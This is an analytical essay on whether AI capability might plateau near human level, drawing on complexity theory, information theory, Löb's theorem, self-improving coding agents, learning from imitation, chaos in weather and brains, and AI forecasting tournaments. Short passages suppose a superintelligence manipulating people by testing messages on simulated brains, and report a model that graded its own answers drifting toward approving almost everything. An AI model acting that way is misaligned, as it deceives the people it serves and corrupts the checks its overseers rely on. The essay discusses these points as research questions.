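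Finally, small advantages can add up to large ones. In 2016 the chess program Komodo had a rating of about 3358, and Magnus Carlsen's highest rating was 2882. The difference gives Komodo an expected score of about 94% per game. If that were its chance of winning each game, it would win 99.8% of five-game matches. The same thing happens in any project where every step has to go right. In a project with 200 steps, raising the chance of getting each step right from 99% to 99.9% raises the chance of completing the project from about 13% to about 82%.

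We can learn something practical about the limits of AI from complexity theory, although *10 quick takes about AGI* goes further than Gwern and claims that we can't. If the best known method for a problem takes 2^*n* steps, that is evidence that large instances will be difficult, just as a method that takes close to *n* steps is evidence that they will be easy. But this evidence is about the problem, so it applies to people as much as to machines.

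### Is human-like behaviour too hard to learn?

In 2024 the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and five colleagues published a theorem that seems to place creating human-level AI itself among the hard problems. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* describes an engineer who tries to create human-like AI by machine learning. The engineer can sample examples of how humans behave in particular situations, and must find a program within a given length that behaves appropriately in new situations noticeably more often than chance.

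Van Rooij and her colleagues prove that, if a standard assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP is true, no method can do this efficiently in every case. They show that a fast method would also solve another learning problem that is known to be NP-hard. In that problem, either some short program fits the data perfectly or no short program does better than chance, and the task is to tell which. They conclude that creating human-like or human-level AI in this way is intractable.

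The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy published a rebuttal the same year. He argued that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about the data, because it allows patterns of situations and behaviour that need not resemble anything people do. Human behaviour is highly structured. A repaired proof would have to define "human-like" precisely and show that the resulting data are still hard to learn. It would also have to account for real learning systems favouring some patterns over others, since the favoured patterns may be the ones that human behaviour contains.

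Guerzhoy's objection is convincing, partly because the theorem's standard for success is so low. Language models already predict the next word of human writing far better than chance, so at least that part of human behaviour is not a worst case. The no-free-lunch theorem has the same limitation, since it also covers vast numbers of patterns that never occur.

Even if the theorem did apply to real human behaviour, it would put the ceiling below human level rather than just above it, because machines would be unable to learn to behave like people. The theorem also doesn't apply to systems that learn without copying people, such as chess programs that improve by playing against themselves.

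### P versus NP in December 2026

As of 3 December 2026, nobody had settled P versus NP, but most theorists believe the classes are different. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) gives two of the usual reasons, though neither is a proof: many people have tried and failed to find a fast method for an NP-complete problem, and a single such method would make every problem in NP easy. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, says his confidence that P ≠ NP fell from 97% to 95% in the autumn and then rose to 96%, because of two results that AI systems had found.

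The first refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false satisfies every condition on a list. A typical condition is "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The hypothesis was that, for some constant *c* above zero, every method needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case for *n* variables. OpenAI and Anthropic both published faster methods in October. The exponent in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) eventually falls below any fixed fraction of *n*, as the title indicates.

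In 2016, Fortnow said that computer scientists would probably not disprove an even stronger version of this hypothesis in the near future. Any ceiling that relied on it would have failed ten years later. Most limits from complexity theory share this weakness because they rest on conjectures.

However, the new methods have no practical use. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the OpenAI algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits. No computer could store an input that large. A method can therefore be much faster in theory but no faster on any problem that someone could write down.

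The second result was a proof of Leslie Valiant's conjecture that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. Anthropic published it on 23 November, and OpenAI did later the same day. The determinant and the permanent each combine the numbers in a square grid, using formulas that differ only in some plus and minus signs. Addition and multiplication are enough to calculate the determinant quickly, but the theorem shows that for the permanent, the number of these operations must grow faster than any fixed power of the grid's size. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that this doesn't settle P versus NP, because ordinary programs may be more powerful than calculations limited to addition and multiplication.

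Aaronson thinks a proof of P ≠ NP could come at any time, while Fortnow thinks the question is still far out of reach for both people and machines. Neither possibility would keep AI near human level.

If P = NP and the method were fast in practice, a computer could quickly find a proof of any theorem that has a reasonably short one. Gödel asked von Neumann about something close to this in 1956. The computer could also break most modern cryptography. Machines would run the method far faster than unaided people, so they would probably move further ahead of us. If the method were like the new one for 3-SAT, almost nothing would change. Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that AI already provides many of the benefits once expected from P = NP, and that we are running out of real-world problems, apart from breaking codes, that would still need P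 = NP.

If P ≠ NP, every method for an NP-complete problem is slow on some instances, presumably including whatever methods our brains use. Aaronson, in a passage that Gwern quotes, says that P ≠ NP has no bearing on the differences between humans and machines. To defeat humanity, robots would only need imperfect rules of thumb that were better than ours, not a fast way to solve every NP problem.

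### Different gains on different problems

How much AI could gain from more computing depends heavily on the problem. Forethought roughly estimated that effective compute could grow by a factor of 10²³ on Earth. This would increase the largest solvable *n* by only about 76 for a problem that takes 2^*n* steps, but would multiply it by about 300 billion for one that takes *n*² steps.

On some tasks, people and AI may remain equal because neither can do them at all. Trying every possible 256-bit key takes up to about 10⁷⁷ attempts. Even if a data centre making 10²² attempts per second became 10²³ times faster, it would need more than 10²⁴ years. But this limit applies to one way of attacking one kind of problem. Designing a drug, finding a proof or running a company can also involve problems that no one can solve perfectly, yet some people are already much better at these tasks than others.

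## Can people build something that reasons better than they do?

The general rule that nothing can reason better than its maker is false. Evolution produced people without reasoning at all, and people have written chess programs that beat them easily. If the rule were true, AI would stop near human level because people make it, and a ceiling there wouldn't be a coincidence. Bringsjord's version, that ordinary computation can't create a mind like ours, depends on people being hypercomputers, and Naam's argument was about how hard it is to design a successor. Other versions start from real theorems and experiments about information, proof and learning from human examples.

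### How much information can a program create?

The Kolmogorov complexity of a text is the length of the shortest program that prints it, in some fixed programming language. A million zeros have very low complexity, and so do the first million digits of pi, which look random but come from a short program. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits, because there are too few short programs to print all the possible records. Fewer than one record in a thousand can be printed by a program more than ten bits shorter than the record.

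Running a program adds almost nothing to this quantity. If a program *p* turns an input *x* into an output *y*, then "produce *x*, then run *p* on it" is also a program that prints *y*. The complexity of *y* is therefore at most the complexity of *x* plus the length of *p*, plus a small constant. An AI system that people wrote would thus contain almost no information beyond what they and their data supplied.

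The same reasoning applies to a program that rewrites itself. Yampolskiy (2015) reports a proof by Matt Mahoney that the complexity of such a program grows at most as fast as the logarithm of the number of rewrites, because the first version and the number *n* are enough to specify the *n*th version. A billion rewrites would add only a few dozen bits of complexity.

Chess shows that these bits don't measure ability. If they did, self-improvement would be practically impossible. A program for perfect play can follow every possible line to the end of the game and work backwards, always choosing the move with the best guaranteed result. The program fits on a few pages, so a table of the perfect move in every position also has very low complexity, although no one could ever store the table. A beginner who has just learned the rules already has nearly all the information that perfect play requires.

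The beginner lacks computation. There are more than 10⁴⁴ legal chess positions, and a program that examined 10¹⁸ of them per second would need over three billion billion years to get through them all. Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so it can't distinguish this uselessly slow program from one that plays almost as well in a few minutes. A gigabyte of coin tosses also has a far higher Kolmogorov complexity than any chess program.

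*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) argues that the rule against creating information fails for observers with limited computing time. For example, cryptographers use generators that turn a short secret number into a long string of digits. To an observer with unlimited time, the string contains only the information in the secret number, but no realistic observer can distinguish it from coin tosses, so to them almost every digit is new. Other simple rules produce both randomness and patterns that a limited observer can learn from.

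Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, give a simpler case. Suppose a coin is in one of 1,024 boxes, so finding it provides ten bits of information. Someone with time to open only half the boxes gains 5.5 bits on average, and someone who can open them all gains ten. Neither person violates any law about information. Such laws set a maximum that all reasoners share, but a reasoner with more time or a better method can get much closer to it.

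The rule also applies only to what a program does with information it already has. An AI that reads instruments or runs experiments takes in new information, as scientists do.

### Chaitin's theorem

In the 1970s Gregory Chaitin proved an incompleteness theorem about complexity. For every consistent formal system F with enough arithmetic, there is a number L such that F never proves of any particular text that its complexity is greater than L. Yet all but finitely many texts are that complex. The proof goes like this:

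1. Write a program that searches through the proofs in F until it finds one showing that some text has a complexity greater than L. The program then prints that text.
2. The program has to contain the axioms of F, a search routine and the number L. Writing down L takes only about log L bits, so if L is large enough, the whole program is shorter than L bits.
3. If the search ever succeeded, this short program would print a text that, according to F, no program that short can print.
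4. F can verify the program's run step by step, so it would contradict itself. If F is consistent, the search therefore never succeeds.

Chaitin compared his theorem to being unable to get a twenty-pound theorem out of ten pounds of axioms. But a machine that starts from human axioms can still prove theorems far more complex than those axioms. Peano arithmetic, for example, proves "*n* = *n*" for every number *n*, including numbers far more complex than its axioms. Chaitin's theorem rules out only proofs that a particular text's complexity exceeds a limit L, and mathematicians rarely need such proofs. Two reasoners with the same axioms also have the same L, even if one of them finds a thousand times as many proofs.

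### Can a reasoner prove that its successor is trustworthy?

Another argument is that a reasoner can't vouch for anything as strong as itself. It rests on a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Let F be a consistent system with enough arithmetic for Gödel's second theorem. If F proves "if F proves A, then A is true", then F proves A. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) describes this in terms of trust: a proof system can trust itself about a statement only when it can already prove the statement. The result follows from Gödel's second theorem:

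1. Suppose that F proves "if F proves A, then A is true". Let G be F with "not A" as an extra axiom.
2. In G, A is false, so G proves that F does not prove A.
3. If F does not prove A, then G is consistent, because a contradiction from "not A" would amount to a proof of A. G can follow this argument too, so it proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's second theorem, G must then be inconsistent. "Not A" therefore contradicts F, which means that F proves A.

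In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed why this matters for an AI that builds other AIs. Their example is an agent that acts only when it has proved in F that the action is safe. It tries to build a successor that follows the same rule but finds proofs faster. The agent can't check all the successor's future actions in advance, so it needs a general proof that any action the successor proves safe is safe. If the successor also uses F, the agent needs F to prove "if F proves that this action is safe, then it is safe" for every action. By Löb's theorem, F would then prove that every action is safe, including disastrous ones.

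The agent could approve a successor with weaker axioms if F proves those axioms sound. But each successor would have to give its own successor still weaker axioms, which seems to be the reverse of an intelligence explosion.

However, the generations get weaker only in their axioms. A successor limited to Peano arithmetic could be a billion times as fast as a maker who uses all of set theory, and far better at engineering or medicine. There are also ways around the problem. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests using the second agent only to look for proofs, while the first agent takes all the actions. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) presents two logics of knowledge and belief that avoid the problem. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the problem doesn't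 arise for agents that reason with probabilities, and they sketch conditions under which such agents would keep their properties from one version to the next.

In his post *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky explains that he was interested in proof because the risks of repeated self-modification add up. If each change had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, a hundred changes would have a 63% chance. Löb's theorem is therefore a problem for anyone who wants a guarantee that an AI will stay safe as it improves. Yudkowsky didn't present this problem as a limit on intelligence, and it doesn't prevent an AI from improving without such a guarantee. Engineers hardly ever prove that a new machine is better than the old one before they build it.

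### Testing instead of proving

In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the change will help. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) show that a program that accepts only proven improvements never accepts a bad change but must miss infinitely many good ones.

Moser and colleagues also prove that no program can correctly decide, for every candidate, whether it is a real improvement. As in Strachey's proof, one can write a candidate that runs the checker on the candidate's own code, then performs badly if the checker accepts it and well if the checker rejects it. They say that their theorem doesn't apply to a checker that consults a human. But if people work by computation, the checker and the person together are equivalent to a program, so the theorem applies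 to that combination too. Moser and colleagues don't claim that self-improvement is impossible. A program can reliably find improvements on a test with a time limit if it has a finite list of candidates to try.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a system in which coding agents modify their own software. It starts with one agent, which consists of a language model and the software that lets the model read, write and run code. The agent studies records of its own attempts at programming tasks, then proposes and makes a change to that software. The system tests the new version and archives it if it can still edit code. Any archived version can become the parent of the next one, but those with high scores and few offspring are more likely to be chosen.

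After 80 rounds, the system solved 50% of tasks on SWE-bench, a test based on real software repositories, up from 20%. On Polyglot, another coding test, its score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Among its changes, it had given itself better editing tools and begun to make several attempts at a task and choose the best. The final agents matched or beat comparable open-source agents that people had designed by hand, though not the best commercial ones.

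When the researchers instead had the original agent make all the changes, progress soon slowed, which suggests that the improved agents were better at making further improvements. Some of the gains carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model than the one used in the search, the original agent solved 19% of a set of SWE-bench tasks and the improved agent solved 59.5%.

This system clearly produced something better than itself at a useful task without a proof. But only the software around the language model improved, because the model itself stayed the same. The system also couldn't change the procedure that managed the archive, and a single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

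Later systems have relaxed some of these restrictions. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent partly by how well its descendants do. But *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that current self-improvement consistently levels off and that the changes remain superficial. That is a reason to doubt that such systems can improve without end, but it doesn't show that they level off near human ability. An agent that gets stuck with one model may also do better with the next.

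A more serious weakness of testing is that a score can rise while the ability it is meant to measure falls. Moser and colleagues imagine a program that can solve all 100 tasks in a test but scores zero because it exceeds the time limit. Each update makes the program fast enough on one task but unable to solve another. After 50 updates, its score has risen to 50, while the number of tasks it can solve has fallen from 100 to 50. A test with a longer time limit would show this decline.

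### Can a model outdo the people it learned from?

A system can learn without copying people, so its ability need not be limited to theirs. Language models first learn by predicting text that people wrote, but in 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi from only the rules and games against itself. By looking ahead, it found better moves than its neural network first suggested, then trained the network to choose those moves immediately. The next round of looking ahead therefore began from better guesses. *The Entropy of Artificial Intelligence and a Case Study of AlphaZero* (Zhang, Chen and Peng, 2018) describes its performance in all three games as superhuman.

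Even pure imitation can produce something better than the people it imitates. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained one language model only on records of online chess games by players rated up to 1000, and another only on games by players rated up to 1300. Both models played at a level of around 1500.

The models did this only at a low temperature, a setting that makes a model nearly always choose its most probable move. At the normal setting, a perfect imitator chooses each move as often as its teachers do, mistakes included, so on average it can't beat the best of them. At a low temperature, it nearly always plays the move its teachers chose most often, which is in effect a vote. If three players each find the right move 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, at least two of them find it about 78% of the time.

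Voting stops helping when everyone makes the same mistakes. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them, probably because those players' moves were less varied. The researchers stress that their models only removed errors, and that the experiment gives no evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert couldn't devise. So imitation may take AI a little above its teachers, but this kind of imitation alone would be consistent with a ceiling near human level.

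### Learning from answers that a program can check

Developers now also train language models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. As in AlphaZero's training, a fixed rule determines what counts as success, so the model doesn't need a human example to copy.

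Researchers disagree about how much reinforcement learning adds to a model's reasoning ability. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared models before and after this training, counting a problem as solved if at least one of *k* attempts was right. The trained models did better when *k* was small, but the original models overtook them when *k* was in the tens or hundreds. This could happen if training made a model reliable on problems it already solved occasionally, but also made it stop trying unusual approaches that sometimes solved others.

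*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains why the standard method might get stuck. The method reinforces successful attempts, so a model learns nothing from a problem it never solves, even one just beyond its ability. The paper argues that a suitable curriculum, a planned sequence of training problems, can take a model further.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) objects to counting correct answers alone, because a model that makes hundreds of attempts can reach one by faulty reasoning. When the reasoning also had to be correct, training helped at every number of attempts. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) finds that current methods mostly preserve the range of problems a model can solve, but notes that other researchers see real expansion in areas where the original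 model had little training.

Even if the pessimists are right, the limit they have found is relative to the original model, not to people. A model might succeed once in a million attempts at finding a proof that no person has found. Training it to find such proofs every time would not extend its range by the pessimists' measure, but it would still produce a superhuman mathematician.

### Can a model learn from itself alone?

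A model that had used up all human data might train on its own output instead. Zenil and colleagues show that a new model trained only to match the old model's outputs can at best copy the old model exactly.

In practice, the copy is slightly worse because it learns from a limited sample. Suppose each generation produces N examples, and the next generation matches their frequencies exactly. Diversity, measured as the chance that two random outputs differ, then falls on average by a fraction 1/N with each generation. With 1,000 examples per generation, diversity halves after about 700 generations. Researchers call this kind of degradation model collapse, and it has occurred in real language models.

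A little outside information can prevent it. Zenil and colleagues consider a model that mixes some fresh data from the world into each generation. If the fresh share is a half, then a third, then a quarter and so on, it shrinks towards zero, but the model's original error still disappears. If the share is a quarter, then a ninth, then a sixteenth, the fresh data run out too quickly and half the original error remains forever. (This calculation leaves out sampling noise.)

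Outside information need not come from people. Zenil and colleagues also count experiments, game rules and proof-checking programs, so AlphaZero's self-play is not a closed loop in their sense. They say in their title that self-improvement and the singularity are not near without "symbolic model synthesis", by which they mean building and testing explicit models such as programs and equations. They add that some leading developers' systems, including Fable and Astra, already use it.

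The source of the correction matters. In *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), a model that graded its own answers during training without safeguards drifted towards approving almost everything, and its score on a separate test of following instructions fell by about 19 points. Whether models can keep improving on data they generate themselves is the most contested empirical question in the field, according to *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026). Some researchers regard collapse as a basic obstacle, and others as an engineering problem that better data selection can fix.

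*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) studies a model that trains only on its own outputs that a separate verifier has approved. The model improves at first but eventually converges on what the verifier knows. If the verifier is a person, this is the most plausible way for human ability to limit AI.

But people can often recognise a good answer they could never have found, such as a short proof of an old conjecture. They can also build verifiers that check far more than they could themselves, such as Lean, which checked 17 million lines on the Riemann hypothesis. The limit is likely to be closest to human level in work where human judgement is the only test of quality, such as literary criticism. It should matter much less in medicine, where a trial can show that a treatment works even if every expert expected it to fail.

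## On which tasks is there little room above human performance?

Even if AI can far surpass people in general, it may have little room to do so on some tasks. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) describe tasks so easy that people already do them almost perfectly, and tasks so hard that nobody can do them well, however intelligent they are. They accept that many tasks leave plenty of room above human performance, but argue that some tasks people care about are too hard for any intelligence because they require predicting chaotic systems, in which tiny uncertainties grow exponentially.

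### From noughts and crosses to pinball

Headroom is the distance between the best human performance and the best possible performance, and it varies widely between games. There is none in noughts and crosses but a lot in chess. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) points out that chess programs have been better than the best human since 1997.

The best draughts players have come close to perfect play. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues used computers to prove that neither side can force a win. In 1992 Marion Tinsley, the world's leading player for decades, beat Schaeffer's program Chinook by four wins to two, with 33 draws. Even a perfect program would draw most of its games against someone that good.

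AI Impacts uses pinball as its example of a game in which no one can plan far ahead. Heninger (2023) analyses a simplified version, in which a ball bounces without friction between three disks. Each disk has a radius of 2 centimetres, and the gaps between them are 5 centimetres wide.

1. Suppose the ball's path is off by a tiny distance *d*. It then hits the disk at a slightly different point, where the surface faces a slightly different way. The difference in angle is at least *d*/2, with *d* in centimetres and the angle in radians.
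2. The ball leaves at the same angle to the surface at which it arrived, so the error in its direction is twice as large, or at least *d*.
3. The ball travels at least 5 centimetres to the next disk. By then its path is off by at least 5*d*.

The error therefore grows at least fivefold with every bounce. Heninger takes the width of an atom as the smallest initial error that is physically possible. With that initial error, the ball is off by 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces, which is more than the radius of a disk. Even aiming a million times more precisely would delay this by only eight or nine bounces.

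This limits how far ahead anyone can predict the ball, but not how many points a player can score. Heninger notes that professionals catch the ball with the flippers and aim it at ramps that return it to them, which keeps it away from the chaotic part of the board. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the post, *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, rightly objected that it never shows where the ceiling on skill is, even for humans. An AI with faster reactions or better control of the flippers could outscore every human without predicting the ball any further ahead.

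### How far ahead can anyone forecast the weather?

Chaos is closer than undecidability to the kind of limit that could put a ceiling near human level. It limits how far ahead a reasoner can predict, an ability that varies between reasoners, and more computing power does not remove that limit. The weather is the best-studied case.

Ganguly's formula for the prediction horizon implies that the length of a forecast grows only slowly as measurements improve. If the error doubles every day, each extra day of forecast requires halving the initial error, and ten extra days require dividing it by 1,024. Heninger and Johnson describe this as logarithmic returns.

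If errors double at a fixed rate, long forecasts require very precise measurements but remain possible. Weather forecasts, however, may have an absolute limit. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that small errors grow faster than large ones, so each improvement in the measurements extends the forecast by less than the one before. If halving the error added one day, and each further halving added half as much time as the last, no amount of precision would add more than two days. Meteorologists call this rapid growth of very small errors the butterfly effect.

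Weather simulations become useless after about ten days, according to Heninger and Johnson. Estimates of the absolute limit are not much higher. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the familiar two-week figure to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. A 2019 study estimated that cutting initial errors to a tenth of today's would extend useful forecasts for the middle latitudes to about 15 days. Other simulations suggest 17 days there and more than 20 in the tropics. If these figures are right, a superintelligence could forecast the daily weather only about twice as far ahead as people with satellites and supercomputers already do.

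Vonich and Hakim challenged this limit with GraphCast, Google DeepMind's machine-learned weather model. They started it from the recorded state of the atmosphere on a date in 2020, compared its forecast with the weather that followed, and slightly adjusted the starting state to reduce the error. They repeated this hundreds of times, gradually lengthening the forecast. For 732 starting times, the adjustments reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average. When they fitted 61 cases over 32 days, the forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days by a common standard and still had detectable skill at 33 days.

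The procedure used the weather it was supposed to predict, so these were not real forecasts. Vonich and Hakim say that nobody yet knows how to find such starting states in time for a forecast, and that they have shown only that the states exist. They think the most likely explanation is that the atmosphere's large-scale patterns are predictable for that long. But the adjustments may also have compensated for GraphCast's faults. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting states to Huawei's model Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. They accept that the adjustments mix better measurements with corrections specific to GraphCast.

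Another reason for caution is that AI weather models can't settle by themselves how quickly small errors grow in the real atmosphere. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found that tiny errors grow too slowly in these models, and they attribute this to training data that leave out the smallest and fastest processes. In a simplified mathematical system where they knew the true rate, errors grew about eight times too slowly in an AI model trained only on the large-scale variables. In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) found that four newer models, which produce a range of possible forecasts, also struggled to reproduce the fast early growth of small errors.

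However, the missing detail seems to make AI forecasts better. A version of Pangu-Weather that moves forward 24 hours at a time stays skilful for 9.3 days, while one that moves forward one hour at a time stays skilful for only two days. Hassanzadeh and colleagues suggest that the coarser models learn the average effect of small processes without their rapidly growing errors.

Forecasting the weather from past data alone was once estimated to require about 10³⁰ years of records. Today's models learn from about 40 years of records and outperform the best physics-based models on many measures. The old estimate assumed that forecasters would search the records for a day that resembled the present one, so it was a limit on that method, though people could easily have mistaken it for a limit on forecasting in general.

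Daily weather forecasting may still have a ceiling not far above how far ahead people can already predict. But people may fail to predict other things for reasons other than chaos. AI Impacts thinks that any chaos in the slow movement of rock beneath the Earth's crust would take at least 100,000 years to matter. Earthquakes are hard to predict partly because nobody can measure what is happening inside a fault, and better instruments could change that.

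### Could chaos protect people from manipulation?

A superintelligence might try to manipulate someone by simulating that person's brain, testing messages on the simulation and sending the one that worked best. Heninger and Johnson argue that chaos could prevent this. If the brain amplifies tiny disturbances, even an excellent simulation will soon behave differently from the person. AI Impacts estimates that the simulation would diverge in less than a second wherever the brain is chaotic.

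It is less clear how much of the brain is chaotic. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) describes an experiment on how the retina responds to a flashing light. When the light flashes slowly, the cells respond to every flash in the same way. Above 9 flashes per second the pattern repeats only every second flash, above 12 only every fourth, and above 15 the response is chaotic. Recordings of the whole brain during epileptic seizures are clearly chaotic too, but researchers disagree about whether normal recordings show chaos or just noise. AI Impacts concludes that people can be both very chaotic and very predictable, and can switch quickly between the two.

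This makes it unlikely that anyone could script another person's every thought, but manipulation doesn't require that. A con artist can't predict a victim's exact words either, and adjusts to each reply. An AI that talked to a million people would need to know only what usually works. AI Impacts suspects that the ceiling on persuasion is fairly low, and suggests checking how well the most skilled people can brainwash others, but had not yet done so. The argument from chaos counts against scripting thoughts, but leaves open how much better than us a persuader could be.

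According to AI Impacts, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman think intelligence helps less with long-term goals, where detailed prediction fails and people rely on rules of thumb. As evidence about leadership, they cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. If they are right, an AI might run a company no better than a human chief executive with AI advisers.

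AI Impacts replies that finding good rules of thumb is itself difficult, and that leaders may owe their positions to other qualities, such as charisma. It thinks the argument shows that an AI's advantage could be smaller than people expect, but not that it would be close to zero.

*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that chaos limits human planning too, yet humans plan successfully. Chaos would put the ceiling just above us only if people had already found nearly all the predictable patterns in the world, and that would also rule out most of the progress we still expect to make. People can also sometimes control a chaotic system instead of predicting it. A double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from another, swings chaotically, but rapid vibration can hold it upright. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* points out that a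 good planner would choose plans that don't depend on impossible predictions.

### Are professional forecasters already near the limit?

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* quotes the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predicting that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the people work in teams. Tournaments can test this prediction. Kapoor and Narayanan predict the same about persuading people to act against their own interests. In both cases, they think that people are already close to the limit and that most of the remaining error is irreducible because the events are partly random.

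A common way to score a forecast is to subtract 1 from the forecast probability if the event happened, or 0 if it didn't, and square the result. Lower scores are better. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 60% will score 0.22 on average, and one who says 70% will score 0.21. Even a perfect judge of the odds can therefore improve on the first forecaster by only 0.01.

But the amount of irreducible error depends on what the forecaster knows. An election result that looks 70% certain from the polls may look 95% certain to someone who has found a mistake in them, and that person's average score would be about 0.05. Human performance is near the limit only if there is little useful information left for anyone to notice.

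In forecasting, the best AI systems are so far roughly level with the best people. The forecasting website Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question in summer 2026, down from about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points about 94% of the time. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot.

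Other comparisons also suggest a tie. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several systems statistically level with superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting events. But ForecastBench last collected human forecasts in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation. Also in July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus gave a bot only a 15% chance of winning the summer Metaculus Cup. A bot was leading on 20 August, according to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), and Agence France-Presse later reported that AI systems had finished first and second.

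These results are compatible with Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction, but a tie can't confirm it, because any system that passes from below human level to above it will match people at some point. The choice of questions can also produce a tie, since everyone is equally good at predicting whether the sun will rise tomorrow and equally bad at predicting a coin toss. As Astral Codex Ten notes, a forecasting score shows only who is better, because the share of questions someone gets right depends on how hard the questions are.

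A long plateau would be better evidence of a ceiling. Kapoor and Narayanan would probably be right if new models kept improving at other work but only matched professional forecasters season after season. It is too early to tell. The professionals' lead shrank from 1.25 points in spring 2026 to 0.26 in summer, but chance could easily produce a change that size. For the spring result alone, *FutureEval Spring Results* gives a plausible range from a 4.87-point lead for the professionals to a 2.37-point lead for the bots. Astral Codex Ten expected the answer to be fairly clear within a year and decisive within two.

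Even if AI only ever matched human forecasters in accuracy, it would still have large advantages in speed and cost. Astral Codex Ten's author asked one AI forecaster whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040, and got an answer with 212 sources in five minutes for $8. A team of human superforecasters might take weeks and charge tens of thousands of dollars. The founder of another company said that its AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. Speed probably helped, since an AI can study hundreds of markets a week. The founder didn't expect to repeat this, because the AI had already taken most of the easy money.

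### Chollet's optimality bound

François Chollet, an AI researcher, has a more general reason for thinking there may be little room above us. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he looked for a definition of intelligence that would allow comparisons between AI systems and people. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* summarises his definition as efficiency at acquiring new skills on unknown tasks. By this definition, someone who learns a game in ten rounds is more intelligent than someone who needs a thousand to play it equally well.

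This kind of efficiency has a maximum. Suppose one of 1,024 equally likely rules is correct, and you can find out which only by asking yes-or-no questions. No method can guarantee the answer in fewer than ten questions, so a learner who needs 11 has almost no room to improve. In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Towell quotes a post by Chollet that calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". Chollet compares increasing it to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller, because at some point the ball is so round that further improvement is marginal.

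Towell takes Chollet to mean that people are already close to the bound, on the evidence that they learn from very few examples. People score about 85% on ARC, a set of puzzles Chollet designed that require working out a rule from a few examples. But a high score on puzzles that a person designed doesn't show how close people are to the best possible learner, which in theory would use Solomonoff's ideal method of prediction. Nobody has measured how far short of that method people fall.

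An earlier exchange shows how a learner can be near the bound on some problems and far from it on others. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, which answered a different essay by Chollet in 2017, considers a coin that lands heads 73% of the time. Someone who doesn't know this can use Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of heads at (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2) after *M* heads and *N* tails. After a couple of hundred tosses, this rule does almost as well as predicting 73% from the start. Chollet's ball describes this case well, because hardly any improvement is left.

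Now suppose the sequence is heads, tails, heads, tails and so on. Laplace's rule keeps predicting about 50%, however long the pattern lasts, while a person soon predicts every toss. Solomonoff's method would also learn patterns far too complicated for people to notice, so we may be missing those patterns just as Laplace's rule misses the alternation.

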